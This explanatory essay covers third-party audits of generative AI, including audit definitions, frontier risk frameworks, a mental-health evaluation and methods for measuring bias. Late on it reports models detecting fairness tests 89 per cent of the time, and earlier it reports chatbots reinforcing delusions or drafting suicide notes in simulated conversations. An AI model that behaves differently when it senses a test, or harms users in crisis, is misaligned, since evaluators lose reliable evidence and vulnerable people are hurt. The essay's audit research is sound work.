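# Third-party audits of generative AI: working with independent evaluators across many risks and biases

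## What a third-party audit is and how it differs from other outside testing

In a third-party audit of generative AI, an outside organisation checks a developer's claims and safety practices against stated criteria, using non-public information when the question requires it. Most outside testing of AI does not meet this definition. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind invite experts to attack their models before release, and they give specialist groups early access to measure dangerous abilities. Academics also test publicly available products, often without asking permission. People loosely call all of this auditing, but an expert's afternoon with a chatbot and a months-long review of company records support very different conclusions.

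A generative model is a program trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. The public usually uses a model as part of a system, which also includes filters that block some requests and answers, tools the model can operate (such as a web browser) and an interface. A filter may stop an answer the model alone would give, and a tool may let the model do harm it could not do alone, so a test result for the model does not automatically hold for the system. Developers usually publish a system card, a document about the new model or system, with each major release. Anthropic says its cards include capabilities, known limitations, safety test results and information on training, among other things. The developer writes the card, much as a company prepares its own financial statements before an accountant checks them.

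### Who does the testing

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. Under the definitions in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on audit design for AI, a company that audits its own products performs a first-party audit. A customer or other contractual partner performs a second-party audit, as when a public agency checks a product for bias before buying it. An ostensibly independent body performs a third-party audit, usually using existing standards. First-party audits can be quite formal. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a department that gives the company's board independent assurance about governance and risk, to complement outside evaluation.

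Writers disagree about whether an auditor paid by the developer counts as a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for examiners whom the audited organisation has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, and uses "external" for a hired outsider. By that definition, the accounting firm that signs off a company's books is external. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent attempt to define the practice, uses "third-party" more widely, to include outside bodies that the developer pays. Under this wider usage, readers can infer little about an auditor's independence from the term "third-party" alone.

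### Evaluation, assessment, red teaming and audit

An evaluation is a single test or measurement, for example a set of virology questions and the model's score on them. An assessment is a broader judgment about whether evidence supports a claim, and may draw on many evaluations as well as documents and interviews. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. Red teamers improvise and look for the worst case, whereas a standard evaluation gives every model the same questions.

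The effort can differ enormously. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, estimated that a typical outside red teamer contributes about ten hours, while a specialist group's test suite takes about 10,000 hours of work. These are one blogger's round numbers and are useful only for scale.

An audit also needs a claim or standard to judge against. Brundage and colleagues describe audits in general as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. An evaluator can report the model's score on a biology test, but an auditor has to ask whether the test is relevant to that claim, whether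 the developer tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the model it tested is the one it released.

### The definition of frontier AI auditing

The 2026 definition covers audits of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. In these audits, outsiders verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition requires "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both.

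Verification means confirming that a specific statement is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. It works only on statements precise enough to be false. A company that claims only to have thought about safety before release would pass easily, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply criteria as well. These can come from the company's own policies, the law or good industry practice, so the auditor does not have to invent them.

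Besides early access to the model, non-public information can include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocated its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff, in proportion to what the audit sets out to establish. "Secure" means that the company's sensitive information is protected. For example, the auditor might read documents on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

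Such an audit covers the whole organisation. An unreleased model can still do damage if employees use it internally or someone steals it, and tests of released products would miss both dangers. The definition does not specify how deeply the auditor should investigate, which its proponents address separately with a scale of assurance levels.

This definition is a proposal by people who want auditing to grow. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have a professional stake in the demand for audits because their organisations evaluate AI models. The paper acknowledges that frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, "does not yet exist", but it also counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level of its scale. The two statements are consistent only if the definition describes a goal and the lowest level is a step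 towards it.

### Four cases

A developer may pay an expert to try a model before release. OpenAI calls one version of this subject-matter expert probing, in which specialists test the model on real tasks from their own field and give the company structured comments. OpenAI reports in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch. This work partly meets the condition on access, because an unreleased model is non-public information. It doesn't meet the other two conditions, because the expert has no claim to confirm or standard to apply, and the developer decides what the findings mean for the release.

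A university team that probes a public product is in nearly the opposite position. Nobody hired it, so it counts as a third party even in the narrow sense, and it can choose its own criteria, from privacy law to a norm of equal treatment. It sees only what customers see, but that is often enough to refute a claim. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop at which the researcher Nicholas Carlini described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. One such success disproves any assurance that the model never leaks. A failed attack proves much less, because the team cannot tell whether a filter happened to catch its attempts or whether the company will change the product next week. The team can therefore meet the criteria part in full, but it meets the claims part only partly,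 since it can refute claims but not confirm them, and it does not meet the access condition.

The third case, a review of the developer's own test methods, is harder to classify. In 2025 OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the numbers that make up the trained model, after which anybody could retrain it. The company first retrained the model itself for harmful purposes, to see whether a malicious actor could push it past the danger thresholds in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures dangerous abilities in AI models, reviewed those experiments and made 17 recommendations. The review had all three parts of the definition, with a claim to check, a stated criterion in the thresholds, and access to unpublished material, but only for one experiment on one model. It did not cover the company's wider practices. METR describes the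 scope as intentionally narrow, and OpenAI set the guidelines for which recommendations counted as in scope. METR aimed to help OpenAI reach its own determination, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval.

An accounting-style check against a safety policy, by contrast, covers the organisation broadly but examines little of the science. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer could use internal records to establish, for example, whether the company published its risk reports every three to six months or showed the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, as the policy requires. Such a review has clear criteria, verifies the claim that Anthropic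 follows its own rules, and needs non-public records to do so. By Anthropic's own description, though, the review will address "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it with a dangerous model.

The same policy also provides for a separate review, in which outside experts read nearly unredacted risk reports and publish their view of the reasoning and the level of risk. Anthropic requires this review only in some circumstances, mainly when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Together, the two reviews would meet most of the definition, although Anthropic wrote the criteria for both.

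### From face recognition to GPT-4

Outside audits of algorithms are older than chatbots. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and found that they misclassified gender far more often for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. They worked from the outside, like the university team above. A few years later, researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics' software for screening job candidates, with the company's funding, cooperation and source code. They used non-public evidence to check a specific claim about fairness. The tool had a single purpose, and the legal standard for judging it was comparatively clear.

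*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed that auditors receive privileged, secure access to AI developers' private information and judge whether the developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness are accurate. It acknowledged that the field had no established techniques for such audits.

In the first prominent trial of outside testing, in early 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team looked for signs that the model could gain resources and act on its own. Anthropic arranged similar work on Claude 2. Many observers took this work for auditing, and on 30 May 2024 METR's Beth Barnes posted a correction saying that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had never meant to claim it had.

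Her reasons closely match the later definition. The team lacked the access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was more capable in some relevant respects. Under the confidentiality terms, METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to release. Barnes called the work informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. She said METR's priority was the science of evaluation, which governments or other auditors could then use.

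Six days earlier, Stein-Perlman had complained that developers barely used outside evaluators. He wrote that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, and that he knew of only one recent case in which a developer had shared a model with an outside evaluator before release: Google DeepMind's limited sharing with the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body. He soon corrected the post to add that Google DeepMind had also given several outside groups some weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the option to turn off its safety filters. The correction weakens his complaint but doesn't refute it, since those groups could only send inputs to the model and read its outputs.

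Access improved later that year. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the American and British government institutes jointly tested o1 before its release in December 2024, with access for a limited period. But at the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks and that most still had the same access as the public.

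### Why outsiders, and against what

The case for outside scrutiny begins with the fact that AI companies judge their own work. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told the 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Stanford HAI reports. This can be a problem even when a company acts in good faith. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under its safety policy and disclosed several lapses. One round of tests had finished three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make a model look safer than it is. The company judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right, but it was assessing its own mistakes.

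The Boeing 737 MAX, two crashes of which killed 346 people, shows how badly self-checking can go. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the plane's parts itself, and that 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the regulator inside the company perceived undue pressure from management.

Developers can't replace audits by publishing everything, because some of the evidence is dangerous or legitimately secret. A full account of how a developer tests for help with biological weapons would help someone trying to build one, and details of a safeguard help people get around it. An auditor can read such material in confidence and tell the public whether the developer's conclusion follows from it. Banks and manufacturers already give accountants and security testers access to sensitive records and systems on similar terms.

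The main reason for doubt is that auditors and developers have little agreement on what to audit against. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) warns that every audit will struggle to turn norms such as robustness into something an auditor can measure, and that companies may tune their systems to whichever measure becomes common. Auditors could use developers' own policies instead, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that those of five leading companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a newer arrangement in which evaluators will work inside the company, acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

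Brundage and colleagues answer that auditors can start with existing policies, laws and good practice, and that early norms tend to shape later rules. That seems right for commitments that include a date or a number, but it helps much less when a policy promises only "adequate" safeguards. The auditor then has to decide what counts as adequate, and a developer that fails can reply, with some justification, that it never agreed to that standard.

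## Which risks an evaluation strategy has to cover

Even with a usable standard, an auditor has to decide which harms to apply it to. A developer that calls its testing "holistic" should be able to say, at least, which kinds of harm the testing covers, which groups of people who might be harmed, which stages of a model's life, and whether it covers the organisation as well as the model.

An evaluation strategy has to cover many kinds of harm, from help with a cyberattack to a less favourable reference letter for an applicant with a foreign name. It also has to cover different groups of people, because an average can hide poor results for one group. For example, a model may respond well to a suicidal message in standard English but badly to the same message in another language or dialect. Finally, it has to cover training, internal use, release and later updates, because the danger changes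 between these stages, and a developer can loosen a filter the day after an evaluator has tested it.

An evaluation strategy also has to cover the organisation as a whole, because an auditor who assesses one part correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it. An auditor may examine the flagship product and miss a customer's version with weaker safeguards. The settings may change after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gains tools and works through a long task. Or the company may protect its public product well but its stored model weights badly. Records of computing use can help an auditor avoid such errors, because gaps in them could point to an undisclosed training run.

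Six kinds of harm, five groups of users and four stages make 120 combinations to test, not counting any assessment of the organisation itself. Nobody can test all of them well, so every strategy needs priorities.

### Two lists of priorities

Brundage and colleagues propose four categories for frontier AI audits:

- Intentional misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, for example through cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud or sexual images of people who did not consent.
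- Unintended system behaviour, such as an AI agent that permanently deletes critical files.
- Information security, which includes the theft of model weights and customer data.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that grow out of the way people and AI interact, such as emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

They chose risks that an observer can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. They don't oppose auditing structural changes too, such as a gradual loss of skills as people hand more of their thinking to AI, but this rule leaves those out.

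To check the list, they compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as ones with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a machine learning book. This reasonably supports the list, but a database of incidents is a poor place to look for bias. If a model gives one group slightly worse answers millions of times, each case would look too minor to count, and there may never be an incident to report.

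OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets frontier AI laws, also has four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework concerns severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

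Both lists have four categories, but they overlap only partly. OpenAI's cyber and CBRN categories, and most of its manipulation category, fit inside misuse. Loss of control is one kind of unintended behaviour. Information security isn't one of OpenAI's four categories, but OpenAI covers it in a separate chapter. Emergent social phenomena have no counterpart. The single-incident benchmark also fits such phenomena badly, because a chatbot that contributed to 51 suicides in 51 separate conversations would not obviously reach it.

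OpenAI's coverage of some of its own risk categories is also limited. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing before release. This is plausible for influence campaigns, because they depend on many accounts acting together.

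Neither list gives bias a category. Brundage and colleagues mention biased outputs in their glossary, as a possible cause of unintended behaviour serious enough to risk large-scale harm, but not in their descriptions of the four categories. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for much the same dangers as OpenAI's and adds advanced autonomy. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that most such frameworks have no threshold that activates safeguards when a model performs worse for one racial group or reinforces stereotypes at scale. The two exceptions it names are NVIDIA's framework, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee for mandatory review, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

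A list of risks that includes bias can still be incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework, which includes at-scale discrimination, for omitting loss of control and automated AI research without justification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that existing frameworks tend to focus on a subset of risk domains.

Developers do test for harms outside these frameworks, so a category's absence doesn't prove that they neglect it. However, the absence does affect what happens after a bad result. Under its framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining systemic risk exceeds acceptable levels without adding mitigations, but a bad result on bias does not trigger that rule.

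### What developers and outsiders report

The best evidence on which social harms evaluations cover comes from Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They collected 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They checked these for seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

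For each topic, a source scored 0 for no reported evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for results detailed enough for a reader to interpret. Developers' reporting averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

Some of that gap probably comes from the method. The researchers searched for third-party studies topic by topic, kept only peer-reviewed papers, and added leaderboards, but they counted a developer's release report even if it didn't mention the topic. A specialist paper on bias naturally covers bias in more detail than a general product document. Still, an average below 1 is a problem even without the comparison to outsiders, because it means the typical developer's report contained less than a vague mention.

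Reporting on bias and environmental impact also declined. Meta reported bias evaluations well for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. The decline was uneven across the industry. The average bias score was 0.32 for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 for the 11 released in the third.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers about the reasons. One, from a for-profit developer, said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that they downplayed it "given the current political climate". The same person said evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Sensitive content got the most consistent attention, which interviewees connected with companies' fear for their reputation.

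Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. They can test a public model for stereotypes, but they can't work out its energy use without data on the computing involved. They also can't learn what a content moderator earned unless the developer discloses it. Only about 8 per cent of developers' reports covered labour conditions, and third parties reported almost nothing on the subject.

The study measured how much detail a source gave, so a thorough account of a badly designed bias test would still score 3. It also excluded joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and the British government's institute, because those focus on subjects such as biosecurity. Its figures therefore can't show whether developers examine social harms less than catastrophic ones.

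### Mental health as an outside evaluation

In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of how models respond to users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Tests for weapons or loss of control would miss this kind of harm. The evaluation covered 77 model variants from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek.

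Transluce created 157 simulated users, many deliberately difficult cases, and generated more than 50,000 conversations between them and the models. Automated judges then scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined and validated with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are more exploratory. One of these is helping with fiction that may really be about the user's own suicide.

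Simulation avoids involving real people in crisis and lets researchers test every model with the same user, but an invented user may not talk like a real one. To help with this, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, Axios reported in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026).

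Newer models did much better. Transluce found almost no cases in which they endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These rates come from hard test cases and are a poor guide to how often the problem arises in ordinary use. The comparison is also limited because Transluce could access the older models only through the developer interface, and they may have behaved differently in the consumer apps, with other safeguards in place.

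Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note. Axios reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appears in the same response, so a chatbot may urge someone to seek support and also supply the note. An evaluator who only counted how often models mention a hotline would record that response as a success. The clinicians mattered because evaluators who know only the technology could have built the simulation but might well have scored the wrong thing.

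### A coverage table

A developer can lay out its gaps before testing begins by listing each risk with the evidence and expertise it requires. For a general-purpose assistant that browses the web and works with a user's files, six rows might look like this:

| Risk | Evidence needed | Expertise needed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Tests of the model without its filters; attacks on the filters; comparison of novices with and without the model | Biosecurity, red teaming | Safe proxy tasks may not predict a real attempt |
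| Destructive mistakes by the assistant | Long tasks with real tools in a sealed environment; incident records | Software engineering, AI alignment | New tools and settings after the test |
| Theft of weights or user data | Attempted break-ins; access logs; staff interviews | Information security | Unknown routes into internal systems |
| Harm to users in a mental health crisis | Long simulated conversations; anonymised patterns from real use | Clinical psychology, suicide research | Little evidence on what users do afterwards |
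| Worse service for speakers of a dialect | Matched requests in each dialect; refusal rates by group; accounts from speakers | Linguistics, fairness research, speakers of the dialect | Dialects that nobody thought to include |
| Political influence campaigns | Persuasion experiments; monitoring of suspicious accounts | Political science, threat investigation | Most evidence arrives after release |

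Only three of the six rows, on biological weapons, theft and influence campaigns, clearly match something in OpenAI's framework. Destructive mistakes would match only if they were severe enough. A single evaluator will rarely have all the skills listed in the expertise column, since few suicide researchers can also test a data centre's security.

A filled row in such a table shows that somebody examined the risk, but not how thoroughly. A developer could fill all six rows by spending an afternoon on each. The table also makes the risks look independent of one another, which they often aren't.

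### When one safeguard creates another harm

Filters are the clearest example. Silva and Oduro cite several papers, published between 2020 and 2025, which found that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. For example, a filter trained on data in which people have marked ordinary words of a dialect as offensive can block harmless messages that contain those words.

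Suppose a developer tests a lenient and a strict version of a filter on the same 10,000 requests. Of these, 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 harmless, and speakers of one dialect wrote 900 of the harmless ones. All the numbers below are invented.

| Invented result | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests | 100 (10%) | 40 (4%) |
| Wrongful refusals of all 9,000 harmless requests | 189 (2.1%) | 351 (3.9%) |
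| Wrongful refusals of 8,100 requests in the standard variety | 162 (2%) | 243 (3%) |
| Wrongful refusals of 900 requests in the dialect | 27 (3%) | 108 (12%) |

A misuse specialist sees that the strict filter reduces harmful answers by 60 per cent and recommends it. A usability evaluator sees overall refusals rise by less than two percentage points and probably agrees. Only the last row shows the damage to dialect speakers, whose refusal rate quadruples. They wrote a tenth of the harmless requests but receive half of the 162 wrongful refusals that the strict filter adds. A bias specialist who saw only the refusals would recommend the lenient filter and overlook 60 harmful answers.

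The choice depends on how harmful the answers are as well as how many there are. If the 60 answers contained usable instructions for a biological weapon, most people would accept the refusals while the developer repaired the filter, but few would accept them to prevent mild insults. Better still, the developer could retrain the filter on more examples of the dialect. That might reduce both errors, but the developer would have no reason to try it unless somebody had compared the results side by side.

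Mental health involves a similar trade-off. If a developer responded to *Transluce's* findings by ending any conversation that mentions suicide, its chatbot would give fewer harmful replies. But *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that chatbots that withdraw in this way may leave people feeling dismissed or abandoned, and discourage them from seeking further help.

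### Breadth against depth

Specialists in catastrophic risk argue for prioritizing risks by scale. Silva and Oduro, who disagree, quote two prominent examples from 2023. The physicist Max Tegmark said that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that bias and discrimination threaten humanity less than digital intelligence does, because it could take our place as the "apex intelligence".

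Another argument for concentrating on catastrophic risks is practical and doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks extinction is. Good tests of dangerous abilities take thousands of hours and rare skills, so a developer that spreads the same budget over twenty harms may get twenty shallow tests. A shallow test for biological weapons is arguably worse than none, because it can falsely reassure people. Outsiders can also study stereotypes in a public product and publish what they find, while testing for many catastrophic risks requires an unreleased model or secret information. On this view, scarce privileged access should go to the risks that can't be tested without it.

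A developer's refusal logs, energy data and records of how people in crisis use a chatbot are also private, and Transluce's work shows that such data can make an evaluation of an everyday harm a lot more useful.

Critics reply that people are already suffering the harms at the bottom of the list. Silva and Oduro argue that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or mere bias depends on who is harmed rather than on severity. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers. About 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

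The absence of race from safety papers is partly a result of how the papers were classified. The classification used only titles and abstracts, and its definitions put most work on social bias in the ethics category. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and add a measure that doesn't depend on the classification. Among 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. This is better evidence that researchers in the two fields think about harm separately, though it doesn't show that either field takes resources from the other.

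The same study found that only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, or the control of misbehaving models, a result that is awkward for both camps. Most of the safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. Evaluators also publish outside conferences, so the total amount of work on catastrophic risk is larger, but at these conferences it has hardly crowded out other research.

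The dispute is sharpest if the two kinds of work compete for the same money and staff. Sometimes they do compete, particularly for access to a model before its release. But the developer who told Reuel and colleagues that bias was a low priority attributed this to politics and did not mention the cost of testing for weapons. If that is typical, a company that cut its biosecurity tests would not spend the savings on testing for bias.

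A middle position has support from both sides. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* called on companies to bring in several evaluation organisations to cover priority risk areas, each with deep expertise in its own. The letter's more than 100 signatories include Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, whose tests of face-analysis products helped to start the auditing of bias. Dividing the work this way avoids the twenty shallow tests, but it requires more contracts and gives more people access to secrets.

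By itself, it would not catch the problem with the filter. The misuse team could approve the strict version a month after the bias team tested the lenient one. Somebody has to make sure both teams test the same version of the system, and then compare their results before the developer chooses a setting.

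## How outside auditors measure bias

In the filter example, an evaluator could see the harm to dialect speakers only by comparing their refusal rate with other people's. Every measurement of bias needs such a comparison, because bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes groups of people, without good reason. What the auditor compares depends on the kind of bias:

- Unequal decisions, as when a model that screens job applications shortlists fewer women. The auditor compares the groups' rates of favourable outcomes.
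- Unequal quality of service, such as medical advice that is less accurate in Hindi than in English. The auditor compares error rates, or experts' marks for the answers.
- Stereotyped content, such as stories in which every nurse is a woman. The auditor counts how often the model links each group with a role or trait.
- Political slant. The auditor sends mirrored requests, for example for a speech supporting a tax rise and a speech opposing it, and compares the quality of the results and the number of caveats.
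- Unequal refusals. The auditor compares how often the system turns down harmless requests from each group.

A system can have one of these biases without the others. It might shortlist men and women equally but write weaker cover letters for women.

Stereotypes and political slant are especially hard to measure because the auditor has to choose a baseline. Most American nurses are women, so a model that writes most fictional nurses as women may be reflecting the workforce or reinforcing a stereotype, depending on what the auditor thinks fiction should do. Treating two political positions equally is also a doubtful goal if one depends on a false claim.

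### A repeat audit of face recognition

Quality of service is easier to measure when each question has a right answer. *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of face-analysis products, simply counted how often each product misclassified a person's gender. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products to see whether public criticism had made any difference.

The Gender Shades audit apparently led companies to improve their products. Raji and Buolamwini found that within seven months of the audit, IBM, Microsoft and Face++ had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered, and these misclassified 31.37 and 22.50 per cent of darker-skinned women, respectively.

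The contrast suggests that naming companies publicly pushed them to fix their products, but it doesn't prove this. The first audit didn't score Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have been improving from an even worse start.

Hiring tools are harder to audit this way because there is usually no agreed answer about who deserved an interview. Auditors can instead check whether the system treats the same application differently when the applicant is different.

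### Paired prompts

To test a language model for bias, an auditor writes two prompts that differ only in a name or another group marker and compares the answers. Economists developed this method to study human employers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and found that résumés with distinctively White names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

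In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way. They created pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one applicant in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. For each applicant, the model had to answer yes or no when asked whether the employer should arrange a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs across 6,006 real job postings.

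Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers provide information about bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gave White names an advantage of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs tested.

If names had no effect, these 1,396 pairs would split about evenly. To check, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts, squares the result and divides it by the number of pairs with different answers. That gives 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the uneven split.

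Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they had only one model from 2023. They also point out that a preference for either group violates equal treatment.

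Other audits have found different patterns. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several earlier audits. In a study with 42 prompt templates, models gave less favourable advice about people whose names suggested they were women or from racial minorities, and the least favourable advice about Black women. In another study, with more than 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that sounded White and female.

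### Why the result can change with the question

A language model bases its answer on everything in the prompt, so the wording, the order of the candidates and the form of the question can affect the result, as can the candidates' names. An earlier study of charitable aid found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If that were true in general, an auditor's choice of format could determine which bias the audit found.

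In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. They did not find the reversal. Chance alone would make about two of their 36 planned comparisons between groups look significant, and none was significant after they corrected for this.

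Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by an average of 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest effect of race, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could therefore mistake the effect of position for racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment also shows how a fairness test can fail to measure fairness. The models always ranked four candidates equal when their applications differed only in name. But they also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties are no evidence of racial fairness. When asked what such requests were for, the models identified a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when the candidates' qualifications also varied.

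Rewording the instructions changed the gap between ratings of Black and White applicants by only 0.01 points when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications. Their first comparison had shown a shift of 0.32 points against Black applicants, but the two groups had different applications in that part of the experiment. They tried only two rewordings, and only for hiring, so the result doesn't settle whether wording matters elsewhere. An earlier study of hiring emails, which *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also summarises, found a preference for White over Hispanic applicants that depended on the prompt.

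Names also reveal only part of who somebody is. According to the same summary, models have made racially biased decisions based on dialect alone, so a model could treat Emily and Lakisha identically and still penalise an applicant who writes in African American English.

### The impact ratio

Gao and colleagues reported gaps in percentage points, but how serious a gap is depends on how many people succeed. The human employers in 2004 called back about 9.7 per cent of applicants with White names and 6.5 per cent of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 points. Applicants with Black names were therefore about two thirds as likely to be called back. If the rates had been 50 and 46.8 per cent, the gap would have been the same, but applicants with Black names would have been 94 per cent as likely to be called back.

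The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate of the most favoured group. Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

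Suppose an auditor gives a screening tool independent samples of 1,000 résumés from men and 1,000 from women, and the tool shortlists 300 men and 240 women. The selection rates are 30 and 24 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, exactly at the four-fifths threshold.

Another sample of the same size would probably give a slightly different ratio. To estimate this uncertainty, the auditor can take the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.223. Its standard error is √(0.70/300 + 0.76/240), or about 0.074. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting the results back to ratios gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.69 to 0.93.

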